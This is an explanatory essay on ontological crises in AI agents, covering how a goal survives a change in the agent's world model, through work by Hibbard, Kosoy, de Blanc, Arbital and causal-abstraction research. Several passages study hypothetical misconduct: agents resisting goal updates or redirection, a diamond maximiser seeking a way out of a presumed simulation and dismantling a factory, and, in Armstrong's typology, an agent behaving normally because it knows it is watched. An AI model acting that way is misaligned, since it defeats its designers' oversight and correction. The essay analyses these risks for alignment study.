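Hibbard's first response is to separate learning from acting. One agent builds the model without taking any actions. It learns from the actions of other agents, each of which deals with a single person. When the designers judge the model good enough, a separate agent starts acting with a utility function based on it. This lets the designers choose how accurate the initial function is, but they can't wait for a perfect one. Hibbard calls any convergence to the true model "purely theoretical", because the universe has far too many possible states.

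Hibbard prefers a later design, in which the agent learns the value of its actions from a record of past ones. It scores each past action using the model it had just before acting. The record therefore reflects earlier updates, which should give the agent less reason to resist the next one. Hibbard has no proof that this design preserves the designers' intention, so he suggests estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead.

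### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

An agent with a fixed goal and a good way of modelling the world may still be unable to learn how to achieve something it can't see. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa and may never see the result. Kosoy asks what an agent in this position can learn.

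Averaging over hidden states, as Hibbard does, gives the correct expected utility, but it can hide how badly the agent is doing. In Kosoy's example, an agent has two actions and always receives the same observation. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but two equally likely hypotheses differ on which is which. The starting state is worth 0.5. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent expects a total of 5 whatever it does. An agent that knew the right action would get 9.5 (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …).

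The difference of 4.5 is the agent's regret, the amount it loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. No experience can reduce it. But if we treat the averaged utility as the reward, every state is worth 0.5, and the regret appears to be zero.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) raises a further problem with averaging. Agents with different sensors end up with utility functions over different sets of observations, so it is impossible to say whether their preferences agree.

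Kosoy's solution is to let the reward depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. An "instrumental state" consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under every possible course of action from now on. Two hidden states that give all the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. Kosoy also requires that the reward vary continuously, and that the reward for a random mixture of two states be the correspondingly weighted average of their rewards.

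Kosoy proves that the rewards meeting these conditions are exactly the ones an agent could estimate by experiment. For each such reward, there is a procedure that is certain to end and whose result on average equals the reward of the starting state.

An experiment to check the inferred state may damage what the agent values. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser that uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but opening the shutter makes the machinery ruin whatever the agent has made. The agent does best by checking occasionally while it learns and otherwise keeping the shutter closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips.

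Kosoy also proves a bound on regret for a simpler case, in which the agent can see every state but does not know what the states mean. A robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier, though it can find out by weighing one. As the agent gives more weight to the future, its average loss per step falls towards zero, at worst in proportion to the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. The result assumes that the agent can't make irreversible mistakes and that its experiments have a bounded expected length.

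Because instrumental states depend only on actions and observations, these rewards are defined in every ontology. Unlike a goal about current readings, they can refer to things the agent isn't looking at. But they must be the same for outcomes that no later experiment could tell apart. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that may have to block a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, the reward for being destroyed is the same whether or not the person it guards survives.

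Tampering raises the same difficulty. If the agent in the room can undo its tampering, it could restore the sensor and look, so the reward can still depend on whether the room is clean. If the tampering is permanent and the agent has no other way to check, a clean room and a dirty one become the same instrumental state. The designers could give that state a low reward, but they would have to recognise it from its pattern of actions and observations.

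In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study an agent that observes the state but not always the reward. A "monitor" sometimes hides the reward, as when a human supervisor leaves although the task has not changed, and some rewards may stay hidden forever. Their algorithm tries hard to observe every reward, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. Given a choice between gold and an unobservable outcome that could be treasure or a snake, it takes the gold. They prove a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs to come close to the best policy under this pessimistic assumption. But they assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, which rules out a sensor forced to read "clean".

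Kosoy leaves open how designers should specify a reward over instrumental states. They would probably start with a goal in one ontology, such as a count of diamonds in a model made of indivisible carbon atoms. That goal defines rewards only for the states in that model, so many reward functions over all instrumental states would agree with it. Kosoy suggests choosing the one with the shortest description, but does not show that that function would count what the designers would recognise as diamonds.

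## What goes wrong when the agent discovers new physics?

An agent can use a count of diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms as its goal as long as it believes in indivisible atoms. De Blanc asks what should happen when it stops believing in them. His own example is an agent whose model of the world is classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how the atoms in the region move, so the designers can write the utility function as a calculation that takes in the motion of every atom and returns a number.

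Then the agent adopts quantum theory. De Blanc writes that atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental in that theory, so the agent's new ontology may not mention them. The calculation still needs a list of atoms and their speeds, which the new model doesn't contain. In this original form of the ontological crisis, the agent predicts the world better than before but can't plan until it finds a way to rank possible futures.

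Quantum theory has a perfectly good concept of temperature, but the old function doesn't direct the agent to it. In classical physics, temperature is proportional to the average energy of the atoms' motion, which falls to zero at absolute zero. In quantum theory, the atoms of a solid keep some energy of motion even there. An agent that went on averaging this energy would closely match the modern definition of temperature for the air in a living room, but it would find that a solid at absolute zero is still fairly warm.

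Most people would want the modern definition. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers on AI typically choose examples like this one, where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Relativity creates harder cases because it has no single "now" for distant places. An agent meant to help everyone alive now would have to pick a definition of "now", and it isn't clear which one its designers should prefer.

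### The diamond maximiser

The fullest treatment of a single case is Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The task is to specify a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent has unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the rest of the world, and no rivals like itself. This setup removes most of the usual difficulties. The goal is also about as precise as a goal can be, because the amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms.

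The designers could still fail, either because they don't know what carbon is ultimately made of or because they know but can't find it in the agent's model.

If the agent is a version of AIXI, its programmers will be unable to find where its model represents diamond, because AIXI's programs need only match its inputs and outputs. Arbital uses AIXI-tl, a finite version that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. In an extreme case, one of these programs might predict the agent's webcam input well by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some motive to predict that input. To count diamonds with this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, read its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond, if it has one. Even then, the function could get a count only if the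 civilisation had already worked out how many diamonds exist outside the simulation.

### A universe of classical atoms

An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses that the designers can read. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. It considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, which physicists believed in before they discovered the nucleus. A simulation might represent a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. For any future the agent imagines, the utility function can then count the type-6 objects whose lists consist of exactly four other type-6 objects.

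The designers have to make two patches before the agent can run. Classical physics is wrong about some everyday phenomena, such as how much ultraviolet light a hot object gives off, so the designers add special rules that reproduce whatever they have observed so far. A universe of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or what it sees, so they put a single very powerful computer in every simulated universe to stand for the agent. They then supply a bridge rule, which links a physical description of the world to the observations an agent would have in it. Here the rule converts simulated light on the webcam into webcam data.

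The agent can then learn and plan much as AIXI does, but it maximises the expected amount of diamond, instead of reward, over some period.

Suppose designers in 1900 could have run this agent in the real universe, and it then found evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The sensible response would be to redefine the "carbon atoms" in its utility function in terms of protons and keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, there is no known candidate formula for this step, which it calls rebinding, although de Blanc had proposed a method for small models that matches their states. AIXI-atomic can't attempt rebinding because its hypotheses contain no protons.

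The agent must still explain what it sees. According to Arbital, it would conclude that the universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what reaches the webcam.

This absurd-sounding result follows from a preference for short descriptions. Suppose one hypothesis lists the results of quantum experiments as brute facts, and each result takes one more bit to describe than it would under quantum theory. The computer hypothesis has to describe the computer's layout and program, which takes, say, 10,000 bits, but only once. After that, it predicts the experiments as well as quantum theory does. The two hypotheses have equal weight after 10,000 results. After 10,100, the computer hypothesis has 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) times the weight of the other.

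The figures are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Any collection of universes that allows a large enough general-purpose computer also contains a simulation of every other computable physics, which takes a fixed number of extra bits to describe. An agent limited to classical atoms can therefore still predict quantum experiments, and the limit only affects what it believes is producing the results.

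AIXI-atomic would then try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not claim to know what that would look like in practice.

### One millionth of the probability

The designers could let the agent believe in quantum physics and leave its utility function unchanged. A universe without fundamental carbon contains no objects of type 6, so the function returns zero whatever the agent does. Suppose the evidence leaves a one-in-a-million probability that fundamental carbon exists, with all of that probability on universes that contain a giant computer. The agent can run a diamond factory or look for a way to influence the world outside the computer.

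| | Quantum universe (probability 0.999999) | Atomic universe (probability 0.000001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1,000 tonnes of ordinary diamond, utility 0 | No fundamental diamond, utility 0 | 0 |
| Look for a way out | No diamond, utility 0 | 1 tonne of fundamental diamond, utility 1 | 0.000001 |

The agent looks for a way out. If the function had also counted ordinary diamond, the factory would have scored about 1,000, a billion times as much as the alternative.

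To see why the small probability has so much influence, let *p* be the probability of fundamental carbon, let *c* be the constant utility everywhere else, and let *u*(*a*) be the expected amount of fundamental diamond after action *a* if fundamental carbon exists. The expected utility of *a* is then

$$EU(a) = (1-p)\,c + p\,u(a)$$

and the difference between two actions is

$$EU(a) - EU(b) = p\,\big(u(a)-u(b)\big)$$

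The constant has disappeared, and *p* is a positive number that multiplies every difference, so neither affects which action ranks first. The agent would make the same choice if *p* were one in a billion, or if every quantum universe had a utility of 500.

AIXI-atomic gives quantum universes zero probability, so its expected utilities for the two actions are 0 and 1. These are the numbers in the table divided by *p*, and they lead to the same choice. Arbital concludes that, in general, giving a set of universes zero probability has the same effect on behaviour as giving them all the same utility. So an agent that knows the true physics but values nothing in it behaves the same way as an agent that cannot conceive of that physics.

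Such an agent also has no reason to spare anything in the quantum universe. If it needed the factory's machinery for its search, it would take the factory apart. The designers might try to prevent this by having the agent ignore probabilities as small as one in a million, but then all its actions would have the same expected utility, and its behaviour would depend on how its program happens to break ties.

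### Does a fixed ontology avoid the crisis?

An early objection to this description of the problem is that some agents can never have an ontological crisis. If the designers write an agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function in terms of the same ontology, the agent can't abandon that ontology, whatever it observes. It will either become more and more confused, if its hypotheses are too limited, or model the strange observations in terms of the original ontology, as AIXI-atomic does, if they are rich enough. In both cases the utility function is still defined for every hypothesis the agent has.

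This objection is correct, and it shows that the two examples fail in different ways. De Blanc's agent replaces its model and is left with a utility function it can't evaluate, whereas AIXI-atomic can always evaluate its function. The objection also casts doubt on de Blanc's reason for setting aside agents with a fixed ontology, which was that they are not very powerful. That is true if the ontology is a short list of states, but AIXI-atomic would predict quantum experiments about as well as anyone could once it had overcome the fixed complexity penalty for including the computer in its hypothesis.

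The designers don't get their diamonds from either agent, though, so the objection mostly restates the problem as bad behaviour. In one respect this behaviour is worse than the crisis, because an agent that can't evaluate its utility function may stop or report an error, which somebody may notice. AIXI-atomic never meets anything it would count as an error, and it would have the usual reason to resist if its designers tried to redirect it towards ordinary diamond. The objection does establish that, for such an agent, the mistake happens when the designers choose the prior and the utility function. A procedure for handling crises wouldn't help, because nothing would trigger it.

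Keeping a fixed ontology also takes a lot of computation. To predict the result of one quantum experiment, AIXI-atomic has to simulate a vast computer atom by atom. An agent with unlimited computing power can do this, but an agent with limited power would do much better to adopt a model that makes the same predictions directly. It would then face de Blanc's question of how to translate its goals into the new model.

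### Changes that need no new physics

Arbital recommends designs that don't depend on knowing the final laws of physics. Designers today know about quantum mechanics, so they would not repeat the mistake of 1900, but Arbital notes that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, a short time for a theory to have lasted. Even if physics were finished, an agent could still change how it represents the same facts.

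A realistic agent would use different levels of detail for different problems, treating an aeroplane's wings as shapes when working on aerodynamics and thinking about atoms when doing chemistry. Suppose the diamond-making agent at first stores each carbon atom as a separate object with a list of neighbours. This is very wasteful, since a cubic millimetre of diamond contains about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> atoms. The agent soon learns to replace them all with a single entry giving the crystal's shape, size and material. Its predictions stay the same. But the utility function counts type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours, so its value falls from about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> to zero.

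Arbital argues that the builders of a real diamond maximiser would run into this problem long before the agent began formulating new physics. This seems right, at least for an agent whose utility function is computed directly from its model. Such an agent needs more compact representations just to function, while it might discover new fundamental physics late or never.

In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong suggests thinking of any gain in an agent's capabilities as a change, and presumably an improvement, in its model of the world. He expects very bad results if the model changes while the goals keep their original naive definitions. On this view, the problem arises whenever the agent becomes more capable, even without a dramatic discovery. Armstrong relates this problem to Soares's prediction that capabilities will at some point become much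 easier to generalise than goals.

The size of a change in an agent's model is a poor guide to how hard it is to preserve the agent's goals. Pärnpuu argues that the usual name for this problem covers several problems, some much easier than others. Some changes only add detail, as when an agent that thinks of water as molecules learns that each molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. If a law identifies each old category with a new one, the agent can substitute the new categories for the old ones. Preserving goals is harder when many different arrangements correspond to one old category, as when different physical states can all be pain. Context can also change what a category covers without changing the level of detail. In Pärnpuu's example, a pointing finger can be neutral in one culture and very insulting in another.

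He considers the move to the molecular theory of heat one of the easy cases, because a law connects temperature to the motion of molecules. But he expects the move to quantum theory to require a wider understanding of quantum effects. De Blanc's temperature agent has to make the move to quantum theory, so substitution alone may not be enough.

### When the valued thing does not exist

Some discoveries show that the object of a goal never existed. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless", and one of his examples is an agent whose task is to find his sister, although he has no sister. The utility function might return 1 if the agent finds her and 0 otherwise. This function is still well defined in a world without a sister, where it always returns 0. But if the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the records being wrong, its choices depend entirely on that possibility, as they did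 for the diamond maximiser. The agent may keep searching until it runs out of resources.

Pärnpuu's other example is an agent from the Middle Ages that eradicates witches in order to eradicate disease. If its utility function counts cases of disease, killing witches was only a mistaken means, and the agent can stop when it learns about bacteria without changing its goal. If the function counts witches, the agent has the same problem as the one looking for the sister. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see what would justify the move from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases", but only an agent that values the absence of witches for its own sake would need a link between the two categories.

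People go through both kinds of discovery. LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human case of an ontological crisis, since goals that came from the old view of life may stop making sense. Arbital describes someone who learns that everything consists of atoms and concludes that this leaves no room for love, free will or people. According to Arbital, human desires evolved to respond to the brain's built-in representation of other people, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger them. This person has mistaken a new description of people for a discovery that they don't exist, and a diamond maximiser that ignores ordinary diamond behaves as though it had made the same mistake.

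The old utility function doesn't distinguish between the two situations. Whether the agent searches its new model for fundamental carbon or for witches, it finds nothing. The designers would want the agent to redefine "carbon" and give up on witches, so they have to supply some other test of whether an old concept has a successor. The test would also have to settle borderline cases, such as whether heavier isotopes of carbon count.

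### How bad could it be?

Armstrong classified ontological crises by what they do to the agent, whatever caused them. Pärnpuu reprints his informal typology, which dates from 2011.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility is completely scrambled, and it can't influence it | Uncertain how likely | Low |
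| Its utility is scrambled, but it can influence it | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its utility has a lot of added noise | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Its utility has some added noise | A small chance that it is not so bad, and some precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong rates an agent as most dangerous when its new goals still resemble the old ones, because people would find the change hard to notice. An agent with completely alien goals might reveal the change through its behaviour. But if it is capable enough to realise that people are watching, it would have a reason to act normally whatever its goals were.

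The "low" rating is also doubtful. The diamond maximiser belongs in the row below, where the danger is "very high", because it can still influence its utility in the remaining millionth of the probability, even though nothing it does in the quantum universe changes its utility. An agent would be unable to influence its utility only if it expected the same utility from every action after averaging over all its hypotheses, including the strangest ones. That seems unlikely to happen by accident. The ratings are guesses about agents that nobody had built, and the typology is more useful as a list of possibilities than as an estimate of risk.

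### Is the problem an artefact of the example?

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the diamond example is misleading. Diamond is so easy to define that the example tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. The commenter thinks this is obviously a dead end for any realistic goal, and almost as obviously one for diamonds. In the commenter's view, a realistic agent would learn from its perceptions what words refer to. If its model of physics changed, the mechanism that taught it the meaning of "programmer" could teach it again. More probably, the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs.

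An agent that isn't sure how to reinterpret its goal may be unable to ask its programmers. It has to find them first, and its definition of a programmer may also be in terms of carbon atoms, which its new model of the world doesn't contain.

The comment is persuasive about new physics. Jewellers did not lose track of diamonds when physicists discovered the proton, because they had not learned the word from a description of atoms. An agent that learned the word from examples would probably keep track of diamonds too, and AIXI-atomic is a poor guide to how it would behave. But the commenter grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, and relearning a concept does not solve it. When Hibbard's agent matched "clean" to a new model, the meaning could shift from "free of visible dust" to "free of bacteria" without the word becoming undefined. Similarly,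 an agent that relearns "diamond" after each change of model will always have a utility function it can evaluate, but that function may not count the same stones as before.

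## Can the old goal be translated by matching the two models?

De Blanc's algorithm starts from the model in which the designers wrote the goal, which an agent doesn't use if it relearns "diamond" after each change of model. The algorithm matches the old model's states with those of the new one so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. The agent then values each new state as much as the old states it matches.

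Ideally, the designers would translate the goal before turning the agent on. They would specify a family of possible ontologies, write the utility function for one of them and use the algorithm to translate it into the others. The agent would then have a utility function for whichever model it came to believe. De Blanc works out the simpler case of one old model and one new one.

### How the matching works

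De Blanc writes each of his finite-state models as a set of matrices. For every action *x*, a transition matrix *T<sup>x</sup>* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A sensor matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column is a probability distribution. Column 3 of *T<sup>x</sup>*, for example, gives the probability of ending up in each state if the agent takes action *x* in state 3. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

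The translation is a matrix φ with one column for each new state. The column shows how far that state corresponds to each of the old ones, in proportions that add up to 1. The utility of a new state *s* is then the weighted average

$$(U\circ\varphi)(s)=\sum_{t}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$$

where *t* runs over the old states. A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 10 and half to one worth 4 is worth 7.

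De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. Two models with the same structure should match perfectly, and two with nearly the same structure should match nearly perfectly. To measure how well two models match, he adds a second matrix that maps old states to new ones. He calls it φ<sup>−1</sup>, although it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

He then requires that each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations.

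For the size of an error, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution *Q* approximates a true distribution *P*:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two agree. If *P* is certain of an outcome to which *Q* gives a probability of 0.36, the divergence is ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The algorithm looks for the φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> that minimise

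$$\sum_x D_{KL}(T_1^x\|\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D_{KL}(A_1\|A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D_{KL}(T_0^x\|\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})+D_{KL}(A_0\|A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

In its sensor terms, the formula printed in the paper compares *A*<sub>1</sub> with φ<sup>−1</sup>*A*<sub>0</sub>φ. That product is generally undefined, because *A*<sub>0</sub>φ has one row per observation and φ<sup>−1</sup> can only multiply a matrix with one row per old state. The paper's text compares *A*<sub>1</sub> with *A*<sub>0</sub>φ, which is well defined, so the formula above follows the text.

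### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end, and sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc writes that it should intuitively go to the new right end, though at a stretch one might accept it stopping one cell short, since the corridor is longer than expected.

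His program started from random matrices and improved them by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that reduce the error. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

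If a goal gives a utility of 1 to a single old cell and 0 to the rest, that cell's row is the translated utility function. For the goal "right end", the last row gives 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to the rest, as de Blanc hoped.

The two corridors match less well in the middle. In the new model, stepping right from cell 3 takes the agent to cell 4. Simulating this step in the old model gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, new cell 5 about 0.50 and new cell 3 about 0.14. De Blanc remarks that translating back and forth nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true for the old cells, as the two middle ones return to themselves about 85% of the time. But new cell 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

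This matters if the old goal was to stand in the third cell. That cell's row gives about 0.5 to new cell 3 and 1 to new cell 4, so the agent goes to new cell 4. The old third cell was both third from the left and one step from the right end. Those descriptions now fit different cells, and the algorithm gives more weight to the one that is one step from the right end.

Suppose the designers chose the third cell because the wall there has a charging socket, which neither model represents. The socket is now at cell 4 if the agent had overlooked a cell to the left of it, and still at cell 3 if the overlooked cell was to the right. The second matrix, φ<sup>−1</sup>, sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. These numbers only measure how closely the cells' behavior matches between the two models. They look like a sensible estimate of where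 the socket is, but were calculated without any information about sockets.

I would call the result for the right end a translation, because a sensor reading identifies the right end in both models. The result for the third cell is a guess, but the agent would still act on the exact figures. If stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 carried a penalty of 0.4, the agent would take the step to gain 0.504, and if the penalty were 0.6, it would stay.

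### Where matching goes wrong

Each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state has to be matched to some mixture of old states, even if it resembles none of them. Suppose the old model of a vaccine cold store has two states, cold and warm, and the new model adds a third, frozen, in which the vaccine is ruined. If the thermometer reads "cold" in both the cold and the frozen state, the algorithm will match "frozen" with "cold" and give it full utility. This hides the fact that the designers never said what a frozen vaccine was worth.

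Symmetry causes a different failure. Suppose the vaccine is in one of two freezers and the designers value only freezer A, which has a backup generator. The agent can leave the vaccine or move it to the other freezer, and its sensor always gives the same reading. The agent's new model also has a state for each freezer. Matching A with A and B with B gives an error of zero, but so does matching A with B and B with A, because leaving and moving work the same way from either freezer. If the search finds the second match, an agent that is 90% sure the vaccine is in A will move it to B. The agent's beliefs about where the vaccine is would reveal the mistake, but the formula compares only transitions and observations. Under Kosoy's test, the two freezers count as a single instrumental state, so no reward of the kind she allows could be higher for one than for the other either.

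An early objection to the method concerns goals that come in degrees. Suppose a line has ten positions, worth 0 to 9, and the agent discovers that there are actually a hundred. If each old position matches ten new ones, the utility function becomes a staircase, and the agent has no reason to move within a step even though the designers wanted it as far along as possible. Because φ can mix old states, it could smooth out the steps, but the formula doesn't favour smoothness. The designers could add a preference for smooth utility functions, but that would be a further judgement about what they want.

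The search is unreliable. Hill-climbing stops when no small change improves the match, and even in the corridor it stopped at several different matches. The best of ten runs may not be the best possible match, and a different match could produce a different goal.

This method is impractical for larger models. A model with 30 on/off variables has 2<sup>30</sup> states, about a billion, so a matrix between two such models has about 10<sup>18</sup> entries. Besides the question of new sensors and motors, de Blanc leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths.

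In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader called the search for a specific algorithm "highly premature" because upgrading an ontology raises many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why the measure should be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. Approximating a 50/50 distribution by a 90/10 one has a divergence of 0.51, and the reverse has 0.37. The divergence treats one distribution as true, which is defensible here because de Blanc tests each model in turn as an approximation of the other. More seriously, the measure counts an error the same whether it confuses two states of equal value or a good state with a terrible one. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says he wants only to open the subject.

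### Matching when the rewards are known

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a more developed theory of when two states are equivalent. They usually work with Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*). An agent can merge bisimilar states without reducing the reward it can expect to earn.

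The exact version is too strict for most purposes. Suppose a vaccine in one refrigerator has a 10% chance of spoiling at the next step and a vaccine in another has an 11% chance. The two states are not bisimilar, although a manager could treat them alike. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

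$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(s',a)|+\gamma\,W(P_{s,a},P_{s',a};d)\Big)$$

Here *R* is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and *P<sub>s,a</sub>* is the distribution over next states. *W* is the least total movement of probability between states that turns one distribution into the other, with each amount weighted by the distance *d* it moves.

Suppose a vaccine that survives the next step earns 1 per step forever, a spoiled one earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The distance between "safe" and "spoiled" is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The two refrigerators' probabilities differ by one percentage point, so if their immediate rewards are equal, the distance between them is 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, which is exactly the difference in their expected total reward. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this measure penalizes confusing two states heavily only when the confusion affects reward.

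Tao and colleagues extend the distance to states in two different processes, which may even have different actions. They match each action in one process to the most similar action in the other, and use the worst match. They prove that the best achievable values of two states never differ by more than this distance. They also show that if a policy is optimal in the old process, replacing each of its actions with the most similar new one loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the greatest distance between a new state and its old counterpart. With γ = 0.9 and a greatest distance of 0.09, this bound is 1.8.

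Computing these distances is also more predictable than hill-climbing. In the original method of Ferns and colleagues, the time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) gives a faster algorithm for processes without actions. Neither method would be practical for a billion states.

A homomorphism of decision processes matches actions as well as states. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) uses a definition in which the matching of actions can depend on the state. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor earns a reward at either end. Cells 2 and 4 can then merge into "one step from an end" if "left" in cell 2 matches "right" in cell 4. If only the right end earns a reward, cells 2 and 4 can't merge, because matched state-action pairs must have equal rewards, as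 *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out.

The same condition would separate the two freezers, since only one of them earns a reward. But it can't help an agent in an ontological crisis, because the agent has no rewards for its new states and is trying to find them. If the agent uses φ to assign them, every new state has the same reward as its old counterparts by construction, so the condition holds for any φ and can't show which one is right. Similarly, the bound on lost reward could show that an old policy will do well by the translated goal, but not that the translation was correct.

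### Maps between causal models

In De Blanc's models, a state has no internal parts. A structural causal model instead describes the world with variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of others. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly and leaving the other variables' equations unchanged. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse model of this kind correctly summarises a detailed one.

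Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use a function τ that turns each detailed state into a coarse one. They compare two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. The first is to intervene in the detailed model and summarise the result with τ. The second is to summarise the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. The abstraction is exact if the two predictions always agree. Otherwise, its error is the greatest distance between them.

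If the old model is the coarse one, τ takes the place of φ, and the agent can value a detailed state *s* at *U*(τ(*s*)). The test also works better than de Blanc's when the new theory adds detail, because it only requires the old model to be correct about its own coarse variables. De Blanc requires the old model to simulate the new one in full, which a model without protons can't do for one with protons.

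Variables also make the map much smaller. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed ones. If 30 on/off variables form ten groups of three, the map consists of ten tables with eight entries each, instead of one table with about a billion.

Two models that match well on average can still fail to match in unusual states. Suppose the old model has a single temperature for the cold store and the new one has a temperature for each corner. Setting the average temperature to 5 degrees could mean 5 degrees everywhere, or 20 degrees in the corner with the vaccine and 0 in the others. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, where someone heats one corner of a room and freezes the rest. They suggest weighting each detailed intervention by how likely it is, since a heater with a fan will usually warm a room evenly. This is reasonable for a scientist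 but riskier for an agent that searches for the easiest way to reach an average of 5 degrees, because it may choose the states that were given little weight for being rare.

Beckers and colleagues also let the user choose the distance measure, because people care about different variables. A researcher interested in height but not gender can give errors about gender no weight. For an agent's goal, the designers' values would therefore help determine what counts as a good match, whereas de Blanc hoped to find a match from the models' structure alone.

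Several methods learn such maps. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) covers the case closest to de Blanc's, in which both models are fully known. Someone must still specify which detailed variables belong to which coarse one, and the method then learns how their values correspond. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require fully known models. Its method needs data, the causal graphs, which show which variables affect which, and a specification of which interventions correspond. The learning problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

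There may be more than one best match between the two models. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) requires that translating coarse knowledge into the detailed model and back recovers it perfectly. The middle cells of the corridor meet this condition only about 85% of the time. Even with this requirement, several maps can fit the same data, according to *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026). In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) find coarse variables from detailed data alone. Under suitable assumptions, these variables are unique up to simple changes such as relabelling. An agent could look among them for a successor to "carbon", but it would still have to work out which one that was.

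A perfect match is meaningless if the map is very flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study maps between neural networks and the algorithms that people think the networks carry out. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect score with language models whose connections were random, on a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but then the result depends on whether the network stores information linearly. By the same reasoning, an agent with a rich enough model and no limits on φ might find "carbon atoms" in almost anything.

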